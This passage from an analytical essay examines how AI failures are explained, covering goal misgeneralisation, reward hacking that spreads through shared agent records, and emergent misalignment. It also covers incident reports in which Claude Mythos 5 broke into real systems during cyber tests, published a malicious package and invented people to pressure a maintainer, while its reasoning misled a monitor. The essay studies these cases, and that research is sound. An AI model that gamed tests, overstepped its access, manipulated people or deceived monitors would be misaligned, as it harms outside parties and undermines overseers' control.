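where *h* is 1 when a person is in view, which calls for braking, and *s* is a suppressor that blocks the braking completely when it equals 1. The drive *g* speeds the robot up whenever its speed *v* falls below 1 metre per second. In the accident, *h* and *s* are both 1 throughout. The robot never brakes, so the drive stays at zero, and the accident happens after 1.7 seconds.

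A probe would show that the robot had detected the person, but not why it failed to brake. Suppose an investigator switches off the suppressor for the first tenth of a second. The robot starts to brake hard, which seems to identify the cause, but the drive then restores its speed and the accident happens only 0.1 seconds later. If she switches off the suppressor for the whole run, the robot slows to half a metre per second, where the drive cancels the braking (4 × 0.5 = 2). The accident now happens after 3.3 seconds, so she might conclude that the suppressor did not cause it. The robot stops in time, after about a quarter of a metre, only if she also holds the drive at zero, its value in the real accident.

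The suppressor is therefore an actual cause, with the drive as its backup. Ko grades causes by degree of responsibility, 1 divided by the number of components one has to change or hold fixed to prevent the failure. The suppressor scores 1/2, and a cause with ten backups would score 1/11. An engineer needs to know more than the cause to decide what to repair, since a robot with only its suppressor fixed would still hit people, though at a lower speed.

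Ko blames the gap mainly on the questions researchers ask and less on their tools. Researchers tend to change one component at one moment and look at the next action, when they should ask whether the accident would still have happened by the end of the run, and search for backups in each case. This is persuasive for the toy robot, but Ko reports no experiments on real ones, whose controllers may have millions of components to search. The decisive test also forces the robot to slow down with the drive idle, a state its controller would never produce. Ko accepts that this weakens the verdict.

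The proposal also requires a simulator that can replay the accident exactly, and even software agents are hard to replay. Luan, Yu and colleagues (*Repair or Resample?*, 2026) reran 536 failed tasks with the usual randomness in word choice turned off. The same failure recurred only 68 per cent of the time, or 81 per cent when they fed the recorded results of earlier steps back into the run.

The concept of "backup" can help explain successes too, since the backup heads in GPT-2 small help it answer correctly. Similarly, the drive that prevents the repair of Ko's robot from working would keep the robot moving at the right speed on an ordinary trip.

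### Features of a failing robot

Studies of robot controllers also explain failures using the same parts that contribute to successes. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) copied internal activity from one task into a controller facing the scene for another. The controller reproduced the first task's movements in 99.6 per cent of 1,968 episodes, and the method often worked on a physical arm too. The controller seems to have learned to link particular scenes with particular movements. This link lets it put a can of soup in a basket as its trainers demonstrated, and may also explain why it fails when someone moves the camera.

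*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) names features in robot controllers, such as "gripper closing next" and "gripper near bowl". If the first is active and the second is not, the paper's system reports that the robot decided to close its gripper too early. Both features are also active at the right times in successful attempts. The system detected failures well in simulation, but it correctly identified the type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases with one controller and in 3 of 8 on a physical robot.

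Other features seem more specific to failure. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) found one such feature: the robot failed in 29 of the 30 attempts where it was most active. But the feature's activity peaked while the robot hovered almost motionless near an object, so it may just indicate that the robot is stuck. The researchers did not change the feature to test whether it contributes to the failure.

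### Which step to blame

In long runs, researchers often look for the step that went wrong before looking inside the model. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked leading models to find the step that people had labelled as the decisive mistake. The best score was 52 per cent on runs averaging 9 steps and 39 per cent on runs averaging 29.

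The models' mistakes may not fully explain these low scores. Wang, Wen and colleagues used Claude to trace 88 failed runs from the same collection, and in 37 of them the origin of the error was placed before the labelled step. They were looking for the first departure that led to the failure, whereas the labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented it. Some of the disagreement may also come from Claude's own mistakes. *DoVer* (2025) reports that several different changes can each make the same failed run succeed, in which case there may be no single step to find.

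An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues reduced this effect by removing older steps from the model's view, which worked because their task did not depend on those steps. The agent waiting for Alex Turner needed its record of earlier steps to know what it had asked and whom, and on every turn it read in that same record that it had already asked Alex.

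## Do failures look like the pursuit of an aim or like noise?

The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" behaved a little like someone with a goal. It had to ask someone of that name a question, and it made sure an account with that name existed. It then spent 81 turns waiting, which looks much less purposeful.

If ascribing a goal to a system, as in Dennett's intentional stance, is the best way to predict some of its failures, then we can't reserve the vocabulary of goals for successes. Ascribing a goal won't help predict any failures that scatter in no particular direction.

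### The right skill and the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and collects a coin. The coin was worth 10 points and was the only reward. During training it was always at the far right. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it and continued skilfully to the end of the level.

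The researchers counted these runs separately from those in which the agent died or got stuck, which are failures of skill. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skill in new surroundings but pursues a different goal. An observer who assumes that the CoinRun agent wants the coin will often predict its route wrongly. Assuming that it wants to reach the end of the level gives much better predictions. This assumption also explains the agent's successes, because throughout training it collected the coin by running to the end.

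The distinction affects what a developer should do next. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions should reduce its failures of skill, but if it is planning towards the wrong goal, they may just help it reach that goal more reliably.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studied when this happens, using a simulated mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. In most of the training mazes, the cheese was in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in only 1 maze in 100, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 1 per cent of the available reward, so training that gets within 1 per cent of the best possible score can leave the mouse with the wrong goal. Ordinary training produced corner-seeking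 mice until about 10 per cent of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. In a similar task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, placing it away from the dish in 1 per cent of the mazes was enough to prevent the problem.

The researchers checked that the failing mice still scored well at reaching the corner. They also tried a remedy in which a second program looks for mazes where the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score, then trains the mouse on more of them. These mazes tend to have the cheese away from the corner. When only 1 per cent of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere, every version of this remedy produced mice that went for the cheese.

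The mouse may have a goal rather than only a habit like that of Mach's frog, because it can find its way to the corner past walls it has never encountered, which a fixed series of moves could not do. We can therefore predict more by assuming it is heading for the corner than by listing its past movements. But the exact goal is often unclear. The CoinRun agent might be trying to reach the end of the level or just to move right, and in most levels both goals produce the same behavior.

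### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking is scoring well in a way the designer did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Unlike the mouse in the wrong corner, these systems did well by their trainers' measure, but that measure was a poor substitute for what people wanted.

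Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to get past the faulty test. Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated in this way. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those whose record held only honest work.

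The intentional explanation is that the agents wanted the system to accept their work, and the record gave them information about what it would accept. One result supports this particularly well. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents cheated without having seen anyone else do it, compared with 4 of 68 when the record was empty and there was no such sentence.

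Other results fit less well. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell from 96 per cent to 68 per cent, a smaller drop than expected if agents cared only about acceptance. Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat also gave agents a working example of how to pass the test. Among agents working alone, cheats rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60 even when the example was a snippet of code with no author.

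These agents' weights never changed, so whatever goal they had depended heavily on the text in their context. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39 per cent. The corner-seeking mouse, by contrast, has its goal stored in its weights, so the goal persists from maze to maze.

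Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the effect. It never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### A villain in the weights

Training a model on one subject can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming answers that contained security holes, and it then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting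 a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out what had changed, the OpenAI researchers used a tool that divides a model's activity into about 2.1 million features. They picked out the thousand whose activity had risen most after the bad training and strengthened each one in the original model to test its effect. The feature with the strongest effect responded most, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better.

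Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, including villains. A villain might give bad car advice, so training can make such advice more likely by strengthening the villain character, which also strengthens that character's other habits. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in some reasoning models' written working.

Later studies support the claim that the villain persona exists before the bad training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. They searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant pattern of activity before any bad training, which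 makes it harder to dismiss the pattern as a by-product of that training.

A character can explain good conduct as well as bad. Vetter and colleagues also found that bad training weakened features linked to the model's identity as an assistant, and the OpenAI team restored GPT-4o almost completely by training it on just 120 examples of correct code. On this account, helpful answers come from one character and malicious answers from another. This is a shared-terms explanation because it describes both in the vocabulary of persons.

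Imitating a villain is weaker evidence that the model has an aim. Someone who knows about the imitation can predict that the model's ideas for making money will be criminal. But suggesting a bank robbery does not get the model anything, so the character is closer to a style than to a plan. Most of the tests also looked only at single replies.

The bad answers also do not all come from a single villainous character. Several of the features that the OpenAI team found were about sarcasm or satire, and no badly trained model behaved exactly as any one feature would have made it behave. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as broad but uneven across questions. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that bad training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. To separate this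 damage from the assistant turning nasty, it proposes training a model on harmful answers while preserving the way it plays other characters. If the assistant still turned nasty, that would show it can do so without a general collapse.

### Two ways to fail half the tests

A villain ought to be fairly consistent, but many failures are not. A model may fail at a task, then succeed when someone runs it again with the same instructions. Statisticians have a standard way to separate consistent errors from inconsistent ones:

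$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from that average. In an older use of these measures, statisticians train a model many times and compare the results. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) instead run one trained model many times on the same task.

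Suppose that a programming task comes with four tests. Model A passes the first two tests on every attempt and always fails the others. Model B passes each test on half its attempts, at random. Both models fail half the tests on average. If $p_j$ is the share of attempts that pass test $j$, and there are $T$ tests, then the formula becomes

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_j (1-p_j) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_j (1-p_j)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)$$

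For Model A, the squared bias is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5 and the variance is zero. For Model B, both are 0.25. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is zero for Model A and 0.5 for Model B, although the two have the same total error.

Running the model again may well fix the problem for Model B, but never for Model A. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to each question from OpenAI's o4-mini reduced the variance roughly in proportion to the number of answers, without affecting the bias.

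Model B passes or fails by chance, so neither its passes nor its failures are a reason to ascribe a goal to it. Someone who explains the passes by skill and the failures by bad luck is using two vocabularies for a single process.

### Longer working, less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI is more likely to fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess". Their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog illustrates the second kind of failure with an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

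They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, fixing real software, and answering questions about how a model would behave in safety-relevant situations. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula based on the probabilities a model gave each option.

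The clearest result is that the more a model wrote before answering, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were less consistent in their errors, though about equally accurate. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the inconsistency in most models, but this effect was much smaller than that of length.

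Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as inconsistent as those of smaller models, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained very small networks to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

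The models date from 2025, and current ones can work on much longer tasks. The result concerns the kind of errors that remain, not how many there are, so this improvement does not refute it. But it leaves open whether the trend still holds on these longer tasks.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the effect of length. A short argument may make only one or two of the options look plausible, while a long one can make a case for any of them. If so, the scatter would come from the questions and reveal little about the models. Long attempts would still be just as inconsistent, but there would be less reason to expect the same trend in other tasks.

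### Consistent without an aim

A large bias does not imply a goal. GPT-2 small prefers "Courtney" every time it gets the Sara sentence, so all of its error there is bias, yet nobody would say that it is pursuing Courtney. The blogger RobertM similarly objected in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that a broken model which always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. He also objected that the bias of the small networks in the imitation experiment came from lack of ability, not from a wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, worries about models that give consistent answers and pass their tests while their answers gradually stop matching the facts. Such failures would be neither incoherent nor the pursuit of an aim.

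Variance does not rule out a goal either. If a task has only one test, the variance's share of the error is $p$, the pass rate. Suppose the test in Vaid's experiments is whether an agent keeps the rule, and that all the agents working alone had the same 7 per cent chance of cheating. The variance's share is then 0.93, and their cheating looks like almost pure noise. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 6 per cent kept the rule, so the share is 0.06 and the same kind of cheating looks systematic. But a single cheat may be just as purposeful in either group, because the share depends on how often agents cheat and cannot show why they do it.

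Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers behind the hot mess study, accepted the point about the broken model but replied that the measure concerns only the make-up of a model's errors. He added that a model with mostly inconsistent errors would still be safer, because a stray goal would not persist over time or across copies of the model. This defence is reasonable for copies that work separately but less reassuring for copies that read each other's work, because one agent's occasional cheating can become a consistent failure of the group. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried an "accepted" label, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

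"Noise" may also cover several causes that need different repairs. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes an agent that loses track of an early instruction, one that never looks for information it needs, and one that has all the relevant information but weighs it badly. Its author suggests repeating the instruction just before the decision. If the agent then acts correctly, it had probably lost track of the instruction. Nobody has yet sorted the failures in the hot mess study this way, but scatter could have an explanation of this kind, which the formula does not supply.

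### Whether an optimiser can fail

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, rejects the choice between aims and noise. She argues that a chatbot trained on human feedback only ever maximises an objective, and that when its values conflict, "it does not fail — it optimizes". Her main example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers gave a court a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, it said yes. She thinks ChatGPT optimised correctly and the lawyers made the mistake by treating it as a witness.

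This is partly right, because ChatGPT can invent a case without malfunctioning. Sarma also explains flattery well. Training combines accuracy and user approval into a single score, so a model may lose some accuracy if it gains enough approval in return.

However, she treats the training objective as if it were the only standard. The court required the cited decisions to exist, so the output failed by the court's standard, however well it might have scored in training. The citations were wrong even if the lawyers were careless to rely on them.

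Trained systems also fall short of their own training objectives. Training rewarded the mouse only for reaching cheese, so when it ran to an empty corner it did badly on its training objective. Hägele and colleagues allow for this by dividing bias into two parts. The first is the gap between what a model does on average and what its training rewards, and the second is the gap between what training rewards and what the designers intended. The mouse's error belongs to the first part and a flattering chatbot's mostly to the second. Sarma's description fits the chatbot much better than the mouse.

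Training did optimise the mouse's weights for the mazes it met, as she could reply, but this is equally true when the mouse finds the cheese. It describes where the weights came from, and does not imply that the trained mouse searches for the action with the highest reward.

Sarma's argument makes one testable prediction, that a trained model will break any rule under enough pressure. Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rule in Vaid's experiments when most other models did not. Sarma could say that the pressure was too low, and stronger pressure might prove her right. But unless someone can say in advance how much pressure is enough, "it optimises" fits equally well with the agents that cheated and the one that reported the faulty test.

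## What investigators say after an incident, and what they then repair

For people who have to stop a failure from recurring, a vocabulary is justified in practice if it leads them to the repair that works. Different descriptions suggest different repairs. If a chatbot starts giving bad answers, an engineer who is told "a server has the wrong settings" will check the server, but if she is told "it learned from the wrong ratings" she will examine the training.

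Philosophers who study failure analysis have turned this into a criterion. *IBE in engineering science* (González Barman and van Eck, 2020, *European Journal for Philosophy of Science*) argues that an explanation of a malfunction should have "redesign utility", meaning that it should help predict how a changed version of the system would behave. The paper builds on James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock's 2003 account in *Noûs*, which holds that an explanation is deeper the more we can learn from it about what would have happened had things been different. Suppose two bulbs on the same supply are both dark. If we explain this by saying that the supply is off, we can predict that new bulbs would stay dark too, but we can't predict what would light them from the true statement that they have failed to light.

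González Barman and van Eck write that an engineer can compare a failed device with its design, the design with a better one, or normal conditions with those that cause failures. Five investigations of AI systems made different comparisons, which led to different repairs.

### Faults around the model

In August 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the problem to three faults, none of them in the model's weights. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A wrong setting on other servers occasionally gave a high score to words that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question. A fault in the compiler, the software that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chips, sometimes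 made the system leave out the most probable next word.

The compiler fault was almost exactly what engineers call a dormant fault. It had been there for months. A workaround that engineers wrote for a related problem in December 2024 happened to hide it, and the fault took effect when they removed the workaround.

Anthropic corrected the routing, withdrew the bad setting and replaced the method of picking words with a more exact one. It didn't retrain Claude. The explanation implied that the same weights would answer normally on sound servers, and the repair relied on this. Polanyi's burst boiler is a good model for such cases. Claude's abilities still mattered to the investigation. Anthropic's tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

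### Faults in design and training

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software finally detected the danger, it waited a second before acting, a delay Uber had built in to prevent false alarms.

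No part of the software had broken down, so the useful comparison was with a better design. Uber built one that kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere and removed the delay. It then ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. González Barman and van Eck ask for this kind of prediction.

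But the board placed the main cause outside the software. Its statement of probable cause began with the operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking at her phone, then cited Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of operators. An investigation of the software's classifications alone would have left these problems unfixed.

OpenAI explained the flattering version of GPT-4o mainly in terms of its training. It released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it said that it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI tentatively suggested that several changes that had each looked beneficial might together have caused the problem. It restored the earlier version and promised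 to test for flattery and to treat problems of this kind as a reason to block a release.

Restoring the old version showed that something in the update caused the failure, but not that the ratings did. To test that, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without them. Although "sycophancy" can also mean a defect of character, OpenAI used the word only to name the failure. It explained the failure in terms of rewards, which also shape the answers that users have good reason to like.

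### Tasks that nobody could do

Some failures cannot be repaired in either way. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) sorts 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which an AI product did harm by not working into impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about what a product could do. One impossible task was predicting from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a criminal, which researchers at Harrisburg University claimed in 2020 to have done.

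A classifier built for this task could run exactly as its engineers intended and match its training labels well, so it would not be malfunctioning in the strict sense. Looking for a fault would waste an engineer's time, because faces don't contain the information the task requires. Better data or a larger network would not help either, so the right repair is to abandon the task.

The cases that Raji and colleagues collected mostly involved systems that sort people or predict something about them. Unlike those systems, an agent given an impossible task can look for a way around it.

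### From misconfiguration to recklessness

Companies test how well their models can attack computer systems by hiding a piece of data in a simulated network and telling the model to find it. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during such tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software that runs the test. It thought that the models had believed, arguably reasonably, that the real systems were part of a simulation. Most of the repairs it proposed were to the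 tests, including better isolation, closer monitoring and clearer instructions about which systems were in scope.

In September Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis. It had since found a fourth incident, and it admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now named two problems in the models, "biased reasoning" (reading evidence in whatever way justified carrying on) and "recklessness" (a tendency to keep trying to complete a task even when this could do harm). Anthropic also changed its repairs. It expanded training on impossible tasks, in which the model earns a reward only for accepting that the task can't be done, and it set out to make its monitors harder to mislead.

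The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, responded similarly. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, described 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI named the agent's persistence as a cause, along with a hard and sometimes misconfigured task, open internet access, which was deliberate, and the lack of any instruction against such conduct. It promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that every task has an intended solution.

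In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) shifted the focus from AISI's test to the model. It concluded that Mythos 5 had probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", because the model kept finding bad arguments that its target was simulated.

The earlier and later diagnoses are compatible because they compare the incident with different alternatives. The internet connection explains why Mythos 5 did harm in this test and not in a sealed one. But if another model with the same connection would not have done harm, something about Mythos 5 must explain the difference. Both comparisons are useful to someone planning repairs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves.

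| Incident | Terms used | Cause named | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, 2018 | Misclassification, inadequate safety culture | Distracted operator, weak safety procedures; a design that ignored pedestrians outside crossings | New software, closer supervision of operators |
| Flattering GPT-4o, 2025 | Sycophancy, reward signals | Users' ratings and other changes that weakened a check on flattery | Return to the earlier version, new tests before release |
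| Degraded Claude answers, 2025 | Bugs, misconfiguration | Routing, a server setting and a compiler | Corrected servers and code |
| Claude in real systems, 2026 | Operational failure; later, recklessness and biased reasoning | Open internet access; later, the models' dispositions as well | Isolated tests, more training on when to stop, better monitors |
| AISI test, 2026 | Persistence; later, motivated reasoning | Open access and a hard task; later, possibly training that favours finishing tasks | Network controls, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

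### What "reckless" predicts

In ordinary use "reckless" has a fairly definite meaning, though it might be used only to restate what happened, as "failed to light" is for the bulbs. A reckless driver knows that he may hurt someone and drives on, though he might well stop if he were certain he would. Someone who has made an honest mistake should stop when given good evidence of danger, and someone who wants to do harm won't stop even when certain of causing it. The investigators could test these different predictions by replaying an incident from a chosen point with the evidence changed.

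Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the malicious package. When the researchers added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. The share in which it carried on stayed at about 45 per cent, which counts against the explanation that it made an honest mistake. When they added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. This is roughly what a reckless agent would do, rather than a malicious one.

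AISI's replays fit this pattern less well. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of its own earlier work, inserting as many as 16 statements or signs that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. With all 16 included, the model usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the summary also included a section with instructions not to attack, the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

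Where the text appeared may explain part of the difference. Anthropic's decisive line was in the latest output the model had read, while AISI's additions were in a summary. In another experiment, Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 per cent if the model had taken three more turns after the reminder. Anthropic called this a "momentum effect". Unlike "reckless", the phrase does not describe character, and an engineer can draw a more precise remedy from it, which is to repeat the limits often.

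"Reckless" also covers cases that need different repairs. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour. In the unchanged replays, it kept engaging with the company's system about 69 per cent of the time. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23 per cent, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero. Anthropic calls this conduct reckless too, because the model hardly ever checked whether it had permission. But the explanation that it wrongly believed it had permission predicts the results better.

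If recklessness were a general trait, a model that showed it in one situation should also show it in others. Anthropic gave eight models two kinds of simulated task. In the security tests, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent and Sonnet 4.6 in 27 per cent. The other tasks were ordinary programming jobs that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it worked in. Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70 per cent of these runs, Mythos 5 in 59 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. Mythos 5 ranked near the top in both, so "reckless" may describe it. Across all eight models, however, the rank correlation between the two kinds of task was zero, so a model's rank in one did not help predict its rank in the other.

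"Biased reasoning" gave engineers a more useful prediction. If a model argues itself into thinking that nothing is real, its reasoning may also persuade a monitor that reads it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, but about 50 per cent when Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results. Removing the reasoning everywhere would be a mistake, though, since the same monitor caught another model's attack only because that model had written down that it was doing harm.

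It is harder to show that the bias is *motivated*. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One treated the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, although the date was correct. But the maintainer was real, and invalid arguments for that conclusion would have been easier to overlook because it was true. Anthropic explains part of the pattern more simply, saying that models do much of their training in simulations and may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

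That assumption does not explain everything. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly made that judgement after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fresh copies had not read the instructions saying there was no internet access. A better test would be a task that the model could finish only if its surroundings were real. If it then began to find arguments that they were real, it would be right to call its reasoning "motivated".

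### The same words for good conduct

Investigators also describe good conduct in the language of character. In July, Anthropic singled out an unreleased research model for realising that its target was real and stopping without being told to. In September, it wrote that this model had shown some concern for real people and organisations. But in replays that began where the model had stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time, so its restraint may have been partly luck. This suggests that a single decision, good or bad, is poor evidence of how careful a model is, and that investigators need replays in both cases.

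Changing the task had a much larger effect. The research model had looked for other targets after its assigned one shut down. When Anthropic's researchers replayed this and offered the model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, it always took the offer within four turns of finding the target gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into someone's system, which might make it seem relentless, but it had first tried to give up eight times using a command that didn't work.

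AISI names persistence as a cause of its incident, but developers also want models to persist with hard tasks. Anthropic now says it wants models to judge better when to persist and when to be cautious. Before releasing Mythos 5, it trained one version with a few impossible tasks that rewarded stopping, and another without them. It released the second version because its staff found it more usable and the company worried that the tasks made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake and doubts that the tasks caused much laziness.

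Anthropic has since tested the repair by taking a half-trained copy of Mythos 5 and continuing its training with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the new version averaged about 2.8 in simulated tests, compared with 4.1 for the released one. This is the closest that either investigation of Mythos 5 comes to redesign utility for its training. It shows that the measured trait responds to this change, even though Anthropic found no single root cause. The result depends on 12 scenarios and on another model's scoring.

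### Who chooses the words

An obvious objection to this evidence is that companies choose terms that suit them. A developer whose model has broken into someone's database has good reason to prefer "operational failure" to "recklessness". TechSpot mocked Anthropic's early wording as "corpo-speak". Calling the model reckless can also suit the developer, because it draws attention away from the people who trained it.

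In September, Anthropic gave an account less flattering to itself than its July one, blaming a training decision as well as the model. So a company can correct itself, but readers could not have known in July that a correction was coming, and nobody outside OpenAI could check its explanation by retraining GPT-4o with the users' ratings left out.

Outside investigators can ask questions that a company might avoid. The US safety board had no product to defend, and it criticised Uber's safety culture and Arizona's supervision of test cars as well as the software. AISI was less detached because its own staff had opened the internet connection, but it acknowledged this from the start. Its replays are valuable partly because they included models from two companies. In 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra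 in 32 per cent, although Astra usually stated that the results it was getting were fabricated. Claude Opus 5.5 never tried, but it often suspected that its conduct was being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues would not conclude that it was better behaved.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the same events separately. When Anthropic replayed the events from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time and three other models did so between 0 and 13 per cent of the time, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The two teams had shared their findings, so their agreement is not fully independent. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is to review both sets of incidents.

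Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded Mythos 5 for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task. They could change what the model read, but they couldn't test this explanation because they lacked the details of its training and the means to repeat it. Anthropic was able to test it and found that biased reasoning did not become more common over the relevant stage of training.
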